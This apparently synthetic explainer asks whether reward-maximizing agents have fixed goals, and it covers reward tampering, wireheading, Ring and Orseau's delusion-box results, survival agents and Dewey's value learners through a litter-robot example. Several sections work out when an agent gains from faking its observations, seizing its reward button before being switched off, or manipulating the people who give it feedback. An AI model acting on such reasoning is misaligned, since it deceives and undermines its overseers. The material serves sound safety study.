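# Whether maximizing a reward signal counts as having a fixed goal

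## What a reward signal, a utility function and a fixed goal are

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from a number, called the reward, that it receives after acting. Textbooks routinely describe the learner as having a goal. The chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, refers to the agent's "goal of maximizing accumulated reward". If that description is literally true, every such system has the same single goal for as long as it runs, whatever task its designers had in mind. If it is a figure of speech, a trained system may have some other goal, several goals, or none. People who worry about advanced AI have disagreed about this since around 2010, partly because they meant different things by "goal" and "fixed".

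### Reward, policy and utility

Suppose a robot clears litter from a park, and a person presses a button each time it drops a piece in a bin. A receiver inside the robot registers a 1 when the button is pressed and a 0 at every other moment. The reward signal is this stream of ones and zeros, not the person's approval or the clean park. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The two differ if the person dozes off or the robot gets hold of the button.

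The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes it as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. In a present-day robot, the policy would be a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs commands to the wheels and arm.

A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each possible history or state of the world, and so ranks outcomes. It needs no receiver. One can apply it to a history that never happens, which is why it is useful for planning. Write $\tau$ for a complete history. An expected-utility maximizer picks the policy with the highest expected value of $u(\tau)$, where its own model of the world supplies the probabilities. Two utility functions for the robot might be:

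$$u_{\text{reward}}(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N$$

$$u_{\text{litter}}(\tau) = -(\text{pieces of litter on the ground at the end})$$

Maximizing reward is a special case of maximizing utility, in which the utility function is $u_{\text{reward}}$. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, has a utility function of this kind. On an ordinary day, the same actions maximize both $u_{\text{litter}}$ and $u_{\text{reward}}$, but the best actions differ once the robot can reach the button. Either function could express a final goal, which is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A robot with $u_{\text{litter}}$ will also recharge its battery, but only as a means to its final goal.

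This distinction mattered to Friendly AI, the programme associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, which aimed to build AI with a stable and desirable goal system. Its proponents feared that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal would keep that goal and pursue it competently, so they wanted to get the goal right beforehand. Both the fear and the remedy assume that something in the machine is the goal. Critics answered that real learning machines would not run on an explicit, unchanging utility function. If so, there would be no such component for designers to specify or for the machine to protect. From the programme's side, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reinforcement learners apart as agents "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward", and reserves its argument for future systems with a utility function over states of affairs. On that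 account, reinforcement learners do have a single goal, $u_{\text{reward}}$, but the programme was concerned with functions like $u_{\text{litter}}$. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out a practical drawback of functions like $u_{\text{litter}}$, which is that somebody has to write them by hand.

### Planning for reward and being shaped by it

"Reinforcement learner" can refer to two quite different kinds of machine. The first, the planner, contains a model of the park, including the person and her button. Before acting, it uses this model to predict the total reward from each candidate plan, then carries out the plan with the highest total.

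The other machine, the shaped robot, contains a network trained with months of button presses. After each press, a training algorithm adjusted the network so that the actions leading up to the press became more likely in similar situations. This is roughly how policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO work. When the shaped robot drives towards a crisp packet, its calculations need not refer to presses. An engineer could take out the receiver and the robot would still drive towards the packet. Alex Turner starts from this picture in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which claims that systems trained this way will not come to value reward primarily. But the training method alone does not settle whether a system will value reward, since a network shaped by reward could come to do some planning of its own.

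Now suppose the person starts rewarding the robot only for stacking chairs. Once the planner learns to predict the new rewards, it switches to stacking chairs, but its objective is still to get whatever earns reward. The shaped robot keeps clearing litter, because its rule is to do what has earned reward so far. If training continues, the new rewards will gradually turn it into a chair stacker by changing its policy, along with any goal the policy contained.

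The planner has the unchanging objective, not the shaped robot, even though the planner looks flexible and the robot looks rigid. The changing behaviour of learning machines therefore doesn't prove that they lack a fixed goal, since the planner's behaviour changes too.

### Four meanings of a fixed goal

The claim that a system "has a fixed goal" can mean any of the following:

- *Definition*: the mathematical definition of the system contains one unchanging objective.
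- *Representation*: something inside the system stands for that objective and takes part in choosing actions.
- *Choice*: the system chooses the objective over the task when the two come apart.
- *Retention*: the system keeps the objective when it could change itself.

If the objective is reward, the shaped robot has a fixed goal by definition, at least when the training algorithm is counted as part of the system, because that algorithm has optimized expected reward throughout. But the network that drives around the park may contain detectors for wrappers and bins and nothing that represents reward. If the button were on the grass in front of such a robot, it would steer around it to the next wrapper. Reward would then not be the robot's goal, judged by either what it represents or what it chooses.

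A system can also choose reward without representing it. Suppose the button is bright red and the robot bumped into it a few times during training, so the network learned a reflex to steer toward anything red and round. Alone in the park with the button and a heap of litter, this robot goes for the button every time. The preference would disappear if the button were painted green, so a test for choice should use more than one setting. Conversely, a robot that plans with $u_{\text{litter}}$ might represent the button presses in detail, as evidence about which objects the person counts as litter, and still leave the button alone.

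Whether a machine keeps its objective is another separate question, because a formula that never changes doesn't guarantee that the machine will go on applying it. The planner has reward in its definition, represents it, and will choose it over litter. Suppose an engineer offers to replace its planning program with a short loop that holds the button down forever. If the planner counts what the receiver registers after the swap, and predicts that the loop will collect more reward than continued planning would, accepting is the best plan by its own standard. The resulting machine would get a great deal of reward but have no objective. A robot planning with $u_{\text{litter}}$ would refuse the same offer, because a machine that only holds down a button picks up no litter.

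### Gaming, tampering and reward optimizers

Several kinds of misbehaviour look like evidence that a system is after reward, and they differ in how much they show.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its everyday example is a student who copies another student's homework because good answers earn a reward. The litter robot games its specification if it tips out the bin at night and puts the same wrappers back in the morning. The button and the receiver still work as designed, and the robot does drop litter in a bin.

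Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, a system influences the reward function itself, as when the robot takes the button and presses it, or rewires its receiver. In the second, the system influences the information on which the reward depends. For example, if the person watches through a camera, the robot tapes a photograph of a full bin over the lens. The delusion box, a device in the theoretical literature that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, also belongs to the second kind. Writers often use "wireheading" to mean getting high reward by taking over its source or channel. Everitt and colleagues cite a real precedent from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the brains of rats. The rats then pressed a lever for stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep.

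Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering, while a comment under the forum copy of *Specification gaming* treats tampering as one subproblem within the wider problem of specifying a task. Some behavior arguably counts as both, such as a robot pushing litter under the bench, out of the person's sight. The clear cases are still worth distinguishing, because re-binning wrappers leaves the reward mechanism intact, while seizing the button interferes with it.

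Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, the system can either get reward without eating pizza or eat pizza without getting reward. The robot would face a similar choice at a fork in the path, with an unattended reward button on the left and litter on the right that nobody will press the button for collecting. A reward optimizer would reliably turn left, even in parks it has never seen. *Reward is not the optimization target* states explicitly that such a system need not represent reward internally, so the definition is about what the system chooses.

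Gaming cannot establish this. Re-binning wrappers both brings reward and meets the literal test, so a robot pursuing either would do it. Tampering is better evidence but can still mislead. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. That explains why a reward maximizer would seize the button, but other agents could have reasons too. Turner's essay records Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might want control of the button merely to stop anyone from using it to alter its values. A robot devoted to clean parks could seize the button for that reason. The fork in the path is a stronger test because no litter lies to the left, but even a robot that consistently turns left might be pursuing reward only as a means to something else.

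### The triviality problem

There is a cheap way to show that any system whatever maximizes a utility function, and it threatens to empty the whole question. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction, which he notes is older than his post. Take any policy. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

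The policy maximizes $U$ because it earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less. By the same standard, a litter robot with a jammed wheel that turns in circles all day maximizes a utility function that scores turning in circles highest.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Many readers concluded that a sufficiently coherent agent must be goal-directed. Shah's construction shows that this doesn't follow, because the utility function the theorem guarantees may only be a record of the agent's behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with the example of a creature that just twitches. Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments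 do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but maintains that it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness.

Saying that a system "maximizes something" gives almost no information about it unless the function is simple and predicts behaviour that nobody used in writing it down. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to score how well a utility function predicts behaviour. For every level of success an agent could have at a chosen utility function, the method finds the most random policy that reaches that level, so as to assume nothing beyond the success itself. The score is the accuracy of the policy that best predicts what the system does, minus the accuracy of uniform guessing. The paper's example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely. A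 mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and, somewhat oddly, so does one that always runs away from it. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any utility function whose value the system cannot affect.

This alone does not rule out Shah's construction, because a deterministic policy gets a perfect score against a function built from that policy. The mouse's score is meaningful because the experimenter chose "gets the cheese" as the candidate beforehand. Another approach is to penalize complicated candidates. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a definition by Kosoy that weighs a utility function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Shah's function is about as long as the policy it copies,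 so it would get little credit for fitting. However, computing Kosoy's measure requires searching over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural definitions are still too permissive unless properly qualified, and gives a stone that craves cheese as an example of what they must exclude.

Both of the robot's utility functions pass these tests well enough, since each is short and yields a prediction about the first day the robot can reach the button. Until then, the robot's behaviour may not distinguish between them, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals and, as Levine notes, many pairings of the two are consistent with the same behaviour. A robot that clears litter every morning may be pursuing a clean park, or it may equally be pursuing button presses because it believes that clearing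 litter is the only way to get them.

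## Theory: what reward maximizers do when they can control their reward

Once the robot can set its own reward, wanting a clean park and wanting button presses lead to different actions. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that he expected AIXI, if everything worked as Hutter had specified, to rearrange its whole future to keep its reward channel at the maximum and to give no weight to anything else, including human lives. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that Hutter had discussed the possibility that an agent might corrupt the source of its rewards. Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist doing this, because hacking its reward was unlikely to help it survive.

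The earlier predictions were informal and concerned one agent. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) analyzed the question mathematically for four idealized agents with different aims. They concluded that a reward maximizer would take control of its own reward, and that an agent with an explicit goal would do much the same thing. This makes the result harder to use in an argument about reward than it first appears.

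### The universal agent

A universal agent is the planner from the park without practical limits. At each step it sends out an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. Each program $q$ starts with a prior probability $\rho(q)$. AIXI uses a prior weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program with about one in a million, so AIXI strongly favors simple explanations. Hutter's overview *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by discarding a program as soon as the program's output conflicts with what has happened.

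Ring and Orseau define the agent's behaviour with three equations. Given the history $h$ so far, the agent takes whichever action has the highest value:

$$a_{t_h} = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; v_{t_h}(ha)$$

where $t_h$ is the current step. The agent cannot be sure which observation an action will bring, so the value of an action is an average over the possible observations, weighted by how probable the remaining programs make them:

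$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

The value of a history is the utility at that point plus the value of the best action available next:

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

Here $u(h)$ is the utility function, and the horizon function $w$ sets the weight given at the present step $t$ to utility at a future step. Each of the last two equations uses the other, so the calculation runs forward through every possible sequence of actions and observations until later steps have negligible weight.

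Suppose the robot looks two steps ahead. It believes that driving a wrapper to the bin earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and that waiting earns nothing. Driving now is worth 0.8, plus another 0.8 for the best action afterwards, or 1.6 in total. Waiting now is worth 0 plus 0.8, so the robot drives.

### Four agents with different aims

Ring and Orseau obtain four agents by plugging different utility and horizon functions into these equations. The agents reason and learn in the same way, so any difference in their behaviour comes from what they value and when.

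| Agent | Utility after each step | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | The latest reward | Equal for every step up to a fixed horizon |
| Goal-seeking agent | 1 when it reaches its goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking agent | 1 if it correctly predicted its observation, otherwise 0 | Equal for every step up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Higher the more possible environments it has ruled out | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead |

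The reward learner, which Ring and Orseau call the reinforcement-learning agent, treats each observation as a pair consisting of a reward between 0 and 1 and everything else it perceives. Its utility function is

$$u(h) = r_{|h|}$$

which is simply the reward in the most recent observation. Summed over the steps up to its horizon, this is the $u_{\text{reward}}$ of the litter robot. AIXI is the reward learner with the particular prior described above, but the argument about reward doesn't depend on that prior. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, makes this point in his restatement of the results.

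The goal-seeking agent is closer to what the Friendly AI programme had in mind, because its designers write the goal into the utility function. It can reach the goal at most once, and it prefers to do so early. However, Ring and Orseau let the utility function look only at the agent's observations:

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$$

For the robot, $g$ might return 1 the first time the camera shows a park with no litter. This differs from $u_{\text{litter}}$, which counted the pieces of litter on the ground, whether or not a camera was pointing at them.

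The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all programs consistent with its history. A surprising history rules out many programs and leaves $\rho(h)$ small, so this agent looks for observations it could not have predicted. Because only one future step counts, it will accept a period of predictable observations if it expects to have learned more by the end.

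### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then give the agents a way to cheat. They split the world into an inner environment, which corresponds to the park, and a delusion box that sits between the park and the agent. Each action now has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the park, such as driving forward, while $d_t$ is a program for the box to run. If the park sends out the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

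$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

In the robot, the box could be a chip that connects the camera and the reward receiver to the planner and runs any code the planner sends it. At first, the chip passes everything through unchanged, and the robot has to discover by exploring that the chip exists. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment cannot access the program, so nobody in the park could catch the robot by reading the chip.

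The obvious way for a reward learner to use the chip is to replace every reward with 1. The remaining question is how confident it must be that the chip exists before it does this. Let $P$ be its credence that there is a delusion box, and let $r$ be the average reward per step it expects without using the box.

Consider the robot that tries to use the box. If the box exists, the robot gets 1 per step. If there is no box, it gets at least 0. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least

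$$P \cdot 1 + (1-P)\cdot 0 = P$$

Now consider the robot that leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the robot gets $r$ by clearing litter. If there is no box, nobody has said how well it does, but it cannot get more than 1. Its expected reward per step is at most

$$P \cdot r + (1-P)\cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-r)$$

Using the box is certain to be better once the lower limit for using it exceeds the upper limit for leaving it alone:

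$$P > 1 - P(1-r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

This is Ring and Orseau's Statement 1. A robot that expects an average reward of 0.5 from clearing litter will use the box no later than when its credence passes $1/1.5 \approx 0.667$. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$. A more successful robot has less to gain from cheating, so it must be more confident before the guarantee applies. If it could already earn 1 at every step, it would have no reason to prefer the box.

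The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so the robot may start cheating well before its credence gets that high. The derivation assumes the worst case for cheating when there is no box, in which an honest robot would earn a perfect reward and a would-be cheat would earn nothing. Suppose instead that honest work earns $r$ whether or not the box exists, and that trying to use a missing box still earns nothing. Then cheating has the higher expected reward once $P$ exceeds $r$, which is 0.5 for one robot and 0.9 for the other. Even this threshold is probably too high, because each action includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action in the park. The robot can go on clearing litter while it sends code to a chip that may not be there. If sending the code doesn't reduce the reward from its ordinary work, any credence above zero is enough.

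This robot can still think and see after it cheats. The program changes only the reward and can leave the camera images as they were, so the robot still knows where the bins are and who is walking towards it. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use but point out that, unlike the human, it can still reason and receive information from the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box exactly analogous to the rats with electrodes, since in both cases an action directly raises the observed reward. He adds that the analogy cannot be as precise for agents without a reward signal.

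### Why an explicit goal does not help

Ring and Orseau argue that the goal-seeking agent will also use the delusion box, even though it receives no reward signal. The agent needs only a sequence of observations that makes $g$ return 1, and it can program the box to produce one whether or not the park is clean.

The argument again compares two values. Let $k$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of steps needed to achieve the goal without the box. Since each step of delay halves the value of success, using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-k}$, while doing without it is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

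$$P > 2^{\,k-l}$$

Suppose a single picture of a spotless lawn satisfies $g$, and clearing the real lawn takes 11 steps. Then $k-l = -10$, and a credence of $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, is enough to give the agent a reason to cheat. If clearing the lawn took 21 steps, about one in a million would be enough. The required credence falls as the real task gets longer because the agent is impatient. If clearing the lawn were as quick as faking it, the inequality would require a credence above 1, and the argument would give no reason to cheat.

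So the agent with the explicit goal can cheat too. In this example, it is guaranteed to do so at a far lower credence than the reward learner, although the comparison depends heavily on the horizon functions and on how long the task takes. Cheating also leaves it less able to look after itself than the reward learner, because it has to replace the camera images to see a clean park that isn't there, and can then no longer see the real one.

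The prediction-seeking agent behaves similarly for a different reason. Ring and Orseau draw on Hutter's result that a predictor makes roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ errors while learning an environment $q$ with prior probability $\rho(q)$. Each error rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent needs few errors to identify an environment that was probable to begin with. Learning that there is some delusion box is much easier than learning everything about the park. For instance, if the environments with a box have a combined prior probability of $2^{-10}$ and the true environment has a probability of $2^{-1000}$, the agent needs about 10 errors to learn that there is a box and about 1,000 to learn the rest. Once it believes there is a box, it can have the chip send endless zeros and never make another error.

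Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids using the box. When it writes a program for the box, it can learn at most that its environment contains a box, because the program hides the park. The agent's goal is to rule out as many environments as possible, so it does better to look at the park itself. Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal version of this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which leaves room for occasional use. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that the agent may prefer the real environment if it cannot predict that environment and if programs for the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. The second condition matters because pure noise is unpredictable, so a robot that could fill its camera feed with static might find static as good as the park.

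The comparison between the four agents shows that the problem in Statement 1 is not limited to reward signals, and that giving an agent an explicit goal does not necessarily fix it. The agents differ in whether they can raise their own utility by writing their own observations. The reward learner can do this by writing a 1, the goal-seeker by writing a picture and the prediction-seeker by writing zeros. The knowledge-seeker generally cannot, even though its utility also depends only on its history. A goal that concerns the park itself rather than the camera images would be different, and both Daniel Dewey and Hibbard later proposed agents with goals that do not reduce to observations.

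Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Such an agent avoids deceiving itself, but it has no assigned task. If it were put in charge of a park, it might clear the litter or scatter it to see where the wind takes it, depending on which was more informative. Hibbard objects on related grounds that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialized, whereas designers need a method that works for many kinds of agent.

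### From reward to survival

So far, nothing in the park could damage the agent's program. Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, had considered agents that could rewrite themselves in ways that left them unable to maximize their utility. Its best-known case is the simpleton gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer much like the engineer's button-holding loop, and one that a utility maximizer would accept. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* lets the environment rewrite the agent as well. Its Statement 6 compares a reward learner with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue for it in a special case where only two programs are possible, the original reward learner or a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to output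 a reward of 0. They also assume that the original program can fake its reward without losing any information about the inner environment. An optimal reward learner then gets 1 at every step where its code is intact, and less than 1 only after the simpleton has replaced it. Maximizing reward is therefore the same task as preserving the code, and the two agents behave identically. This weakens Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist, since a reward learner can use the box and still watch for threats. However, the equivalence depends on the reward the replacement receives. If the simpleton set the reward to 1 instead of 0, the reward learner would have no reason to prevent the swap, and in the simpleton gambit it would accept one.

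### What the theory can establish

Ring and Orseau specify each agent by a utility function, a horizon function, a prior, and sets of possible actions and observations. Because this definition assumes a utility function, no result from the framework could show that a real artificial general intelligence would have one. A critic could accept every statement in the paper and still doubt that real learning machines work this way. The Friendly AI side did not always take this assumption for granted. In a mailing-list reply about a self-modifying program, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that one should drop the assumption that a Friendly AI must use a utility function. He wanted to allow for any system that outputs decisions, whether or not it obeyed the axioms of expected utility.

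Unlike Shah's construction, the results are still informative, because the theory predicts from one short rule what the agent will do with a device it has never encountered. The prediction doesn't depend on what the designers wanted, so a reward learner that clears litter and one that stacks chairs will both send the box a program that outputs 1. Like the planner in the park, such an agent has reward as its goal by definition, representation and choice. Whether any neural network resembles this agent depends on training, and Turner's objection applies there.

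Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, although they supply proofs where they can. Hibbard notes that the arguments about the box look formal but are not complete proofs. Several of the gaps concern learning. The claims about knowledge-seeking and survival apply directly to optimal agents that already know the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning versions of these agents to converge on the same behaviour, but do not prove this.

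Statement 1 does concern a learning agent, but it assumes that the agent has already explored enough to raise its credence in the box as high as necessary, which may not happen. In an argument adapted from earlier work on AIXI, Ring and Orseau also describe an environment that deletes a survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking the action for good, so it would never notice if the action later became harmless. By similar reasoning, a reward learner that lost reward the first few times it experimented with the chip might never find out what the chip could do.

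Nobody can build a universal agent, which is also a problem. Hutter's overview describes AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm, because a computer could only approach its choices in the limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". They stand outside their environment, interact with it through fixed channels, and have to be larger than the world they reason about. A real robot's computer is a small part of the park, so the robot would have to use a rough model of the park, which might not include the chip.

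An agent that is part of its environment still has an incentive to cheat, and it has more ways to do so because it could affect its own receiver, memory and program. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI and defines a range of agents that are increasingly part of their environment. It identifies opportunities for wireheading and tests them in experiments. These agents plan for reward by construction, so the experiments support the conditional claim about reward maximizers but don't show which real systems are reward maximizers.

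Keeping a goal fixed does not stop an agent from faking its reward. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that self-modification is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. A reward learner could meet both conditions and still cheat, because its current utility function is "the latest reward", which values a faked 1 as much as an earned one. Ring and Orseau note that the problem would remain with a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite increases its expected utility.

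Yudkowsky's 2005 post raises a further difficulty about what "fixed" means. Suppose engineers prove that a self-improving version of AIXI will always maximize its "reward channel". The machine might alter the reward channel so that it refers to an internal counter instead of the big green button. The theorem would still hold and the formal goal would be unchanged, but the machine would now be pursuing something else in the world. Yudkowsky concluded that designers need some way to verify that the formal goal matches what they intended, in addition to a proof that it stays the same.

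The delusion box is also unusually safe to use, because in the basic model nobody interferes with an agent that has switched it on. A robot that grabs the button in a real park may lose it again. Suppose the robot counts reward over the next 100 steps and expects 0.9 per step from clearing litter, for a total of 90. If it takes the button, it gets 1 per step until the person returns and switches the robot off, and nothing after that. Taking the button is worthwhile only if the robot expects to keep it for more than 90 steps. A robot that expects to be caught after 50 steps will keep clearing litter, even with the button in reach, because it expects a reward of 90 from litter and only 50 from the button.

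## Theory: agents that learn their goals or define them on the world

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents had a reason to fake their own observations. Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, which is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from evidence. Bill Hibbard proposed another, which scores its model of the world instead of its camera images. Both agents can pursue more than reward, but each still ranks outcomes by a rule that its designers wrote in advance.

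### Dewey's three agents

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that in the real world reinforcement learning can define only agents "whose goal is to maximize expected rewards". A designer can stipulate on paper that reward arrives only when the agent does the task. But if the reward comes from a person with a button, nobody can stipulate how she and the button will respond to everything a clever machine might try. The designer can choose the person and instruct her, but the agent still ranks futures by the reward signal it receives. Dewey concludes that advanced agents of this kind would often pursue goals that conflict with people's.

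His alternatives change one term in the agent's formula. Let $P(\tau \mid ha)$ be the probability the agent assigns to the complete history $\tau$ if it takes action $a$ after history $h$. A reward maximizer picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid ha)\,(r_1 + \dots + r_N)$$

An observation-utility maximizer replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that its designers chose:

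$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid ha)\, U(\tau)$$

A value learner has many candidate utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one, given the whole history:

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid ha) \sum_{U} P(U \mid \tau)\, U(\tau)$$

An observation-utility maximizer differs from a reward maximizer, even though some circuit in the machine has to compute $U$ and that circuit's output could count as an internal reward. The formula has no term for the circuit's future output. Suppose the robot evaluates a plan to let someone rewire the circuit so that it always outputs 1,000. The robot scores that future with its current $U$, which measures litter, and there would still be plenty of litter, so it has no reason to allow the rewiring.

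This agent may still have an incentive to fake the camera images, as the goal-seeking agent did, because $U$ depends only on its actions and observations. Dewey also points out that any agent can be written in this form, using the same construction as Shah.

### A value learner in the park

Suppose the robot has two candidate utility functions, one for litter and one for chairs, with a credence of 0.5 in each. It has time for only one job. Clearing the litter scores 10 on the litter function and 0 on the chair function, while stacking the chairs scores 0 and 12.

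If the robot hears nothing, clearing litter is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ and stacking chairs is worth $0.5 \times 12 = 6$, so it stacks chairs. Now suppose the person calls out "litter first". The designers told the robot that she would say this with probability 0.9 if litter is what matters and 0.1 if chairs are. By Bayes' rule, its credences become 0.9 for litter and 0.1 for chairs, and it goes to clear the litter.

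| What the robot hears | Credence in litter / chairs | Value of clearing litter | Value of stacking chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 / 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| "Litter first" | 0.9 / 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 |
| "Chairs first" | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 | 10.8 |

An onlooker would say that the robot changed its goal when the person spoke. But the table was complete before she opened her mouth. Each of its six values belongs to one possible history, and nothing that happens in the park alters them. In general, one can define

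$$W(\tau) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid \tau)\, U(\tau)$$

The right-hand side depends only on $\tau$, so $W$ is itself a utility function over histories. An observation-utility maximizer with $U = W$ would do exactly what the value learner does. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* makes this point about Dewey's formalism, where rules that change the utility function according to the history just produce another utility function.

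The value learner is thus flexible about litter and chairs but has a fixed goal by definition. The designers write $W$ down beforehand, unlike the function in Shah's construction. They also have to choose the scale of each candidate, which evidence about the person's wishes doesn't determine. If stacking chairs scored 120 instead of 12 on the chair function, it would still be worth 12 after "litter first", and the robot would ignore the person.

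### When learning pays, and when cheating does

Dewey's formula uses the credences the agent will have at the end of the history, not those it has now. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with a drone that is delivering a sandwich and doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. If the drone uses its present credences, finding out has only a downside, because neither address looks better.

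The same thing happens in the park. If the robot asks the person which job she prefers, it considers the answers "litter first" and "chairs first" equally likely. A value learner therefore expects a value of $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 10.8 = 9.9$ if it asks and 6 if it doesn't, so it should be willing to give up as much as 3.9 units of value to hear the answer.

Now suppose a robot judges everything by its present credences. It expects the answer to send it half the time to clear litter, which it currently values at 5, and half the time to stack chairs, which it values at 6. Asking is therefore worth 5.5, while covering its microphone and stacking chairs is worth 6. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, describes the extreme case, in which such an agent modifies itself to remove its ability to learn. The agent's goal looks more open to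 change than the value learner's, and that openness gives it a reason to prevent further changes.

Judging by future credences creates a different problem, because the agent's own actions help determine those credences. Suppose the robot can play a recording of the person saying "chairs first". If the evidence rule responds only to the sound, playing the recording guarantees 10.8, while asking the person is worth 9.9. So the robot will play the recording and stack chairs, whatever the person wanted.

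A better evidence rule would take account of who pressed "play". The robot would then learn nothing from the recording, its credences would stay at 0.5, and the trick would be worth only 6. More generally, no action should change the credences on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U \mid h') \mid a\big] = P(U \mid h)$$

where $h'$ is the history after the action. An honest question meets this condition. It moves the credence in litter to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the average is still 0.5. Everitt and Hutter's illustration is that deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, although seeing the milk should. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out the conditions under which some kinds of agent have this incentive to choose which values they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

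An evidence rule that handles recordings correctly can still leave an agent with a reason to manipulate the people who give it feedback. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing for this by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains would have positive expected utility for the machine. It may well have for a learner that takes human feedback at face value, since rewritten people would give whatever feedback is easiest to satisfy. The essay proposes that the agent predict changes in its values with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. It calls this "weird doublethink" because the agent must reason as if its actions lacked effects that it otherwise expects them to have.

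### Hibbard's utility on an inferred model

Learning which function is right does not help much if every candidate scores camera images. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the state of that model. In symbols:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, m_h)\, u_0(z)$$

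Here $m_h$ is the model the agent infers from history $h$, $z$ is a possible history of the environment's internal states, and $u_0$ scores those states. For the robot, $z$ includes where the wrappers are and which program is running on the chip between the camera and the planner.

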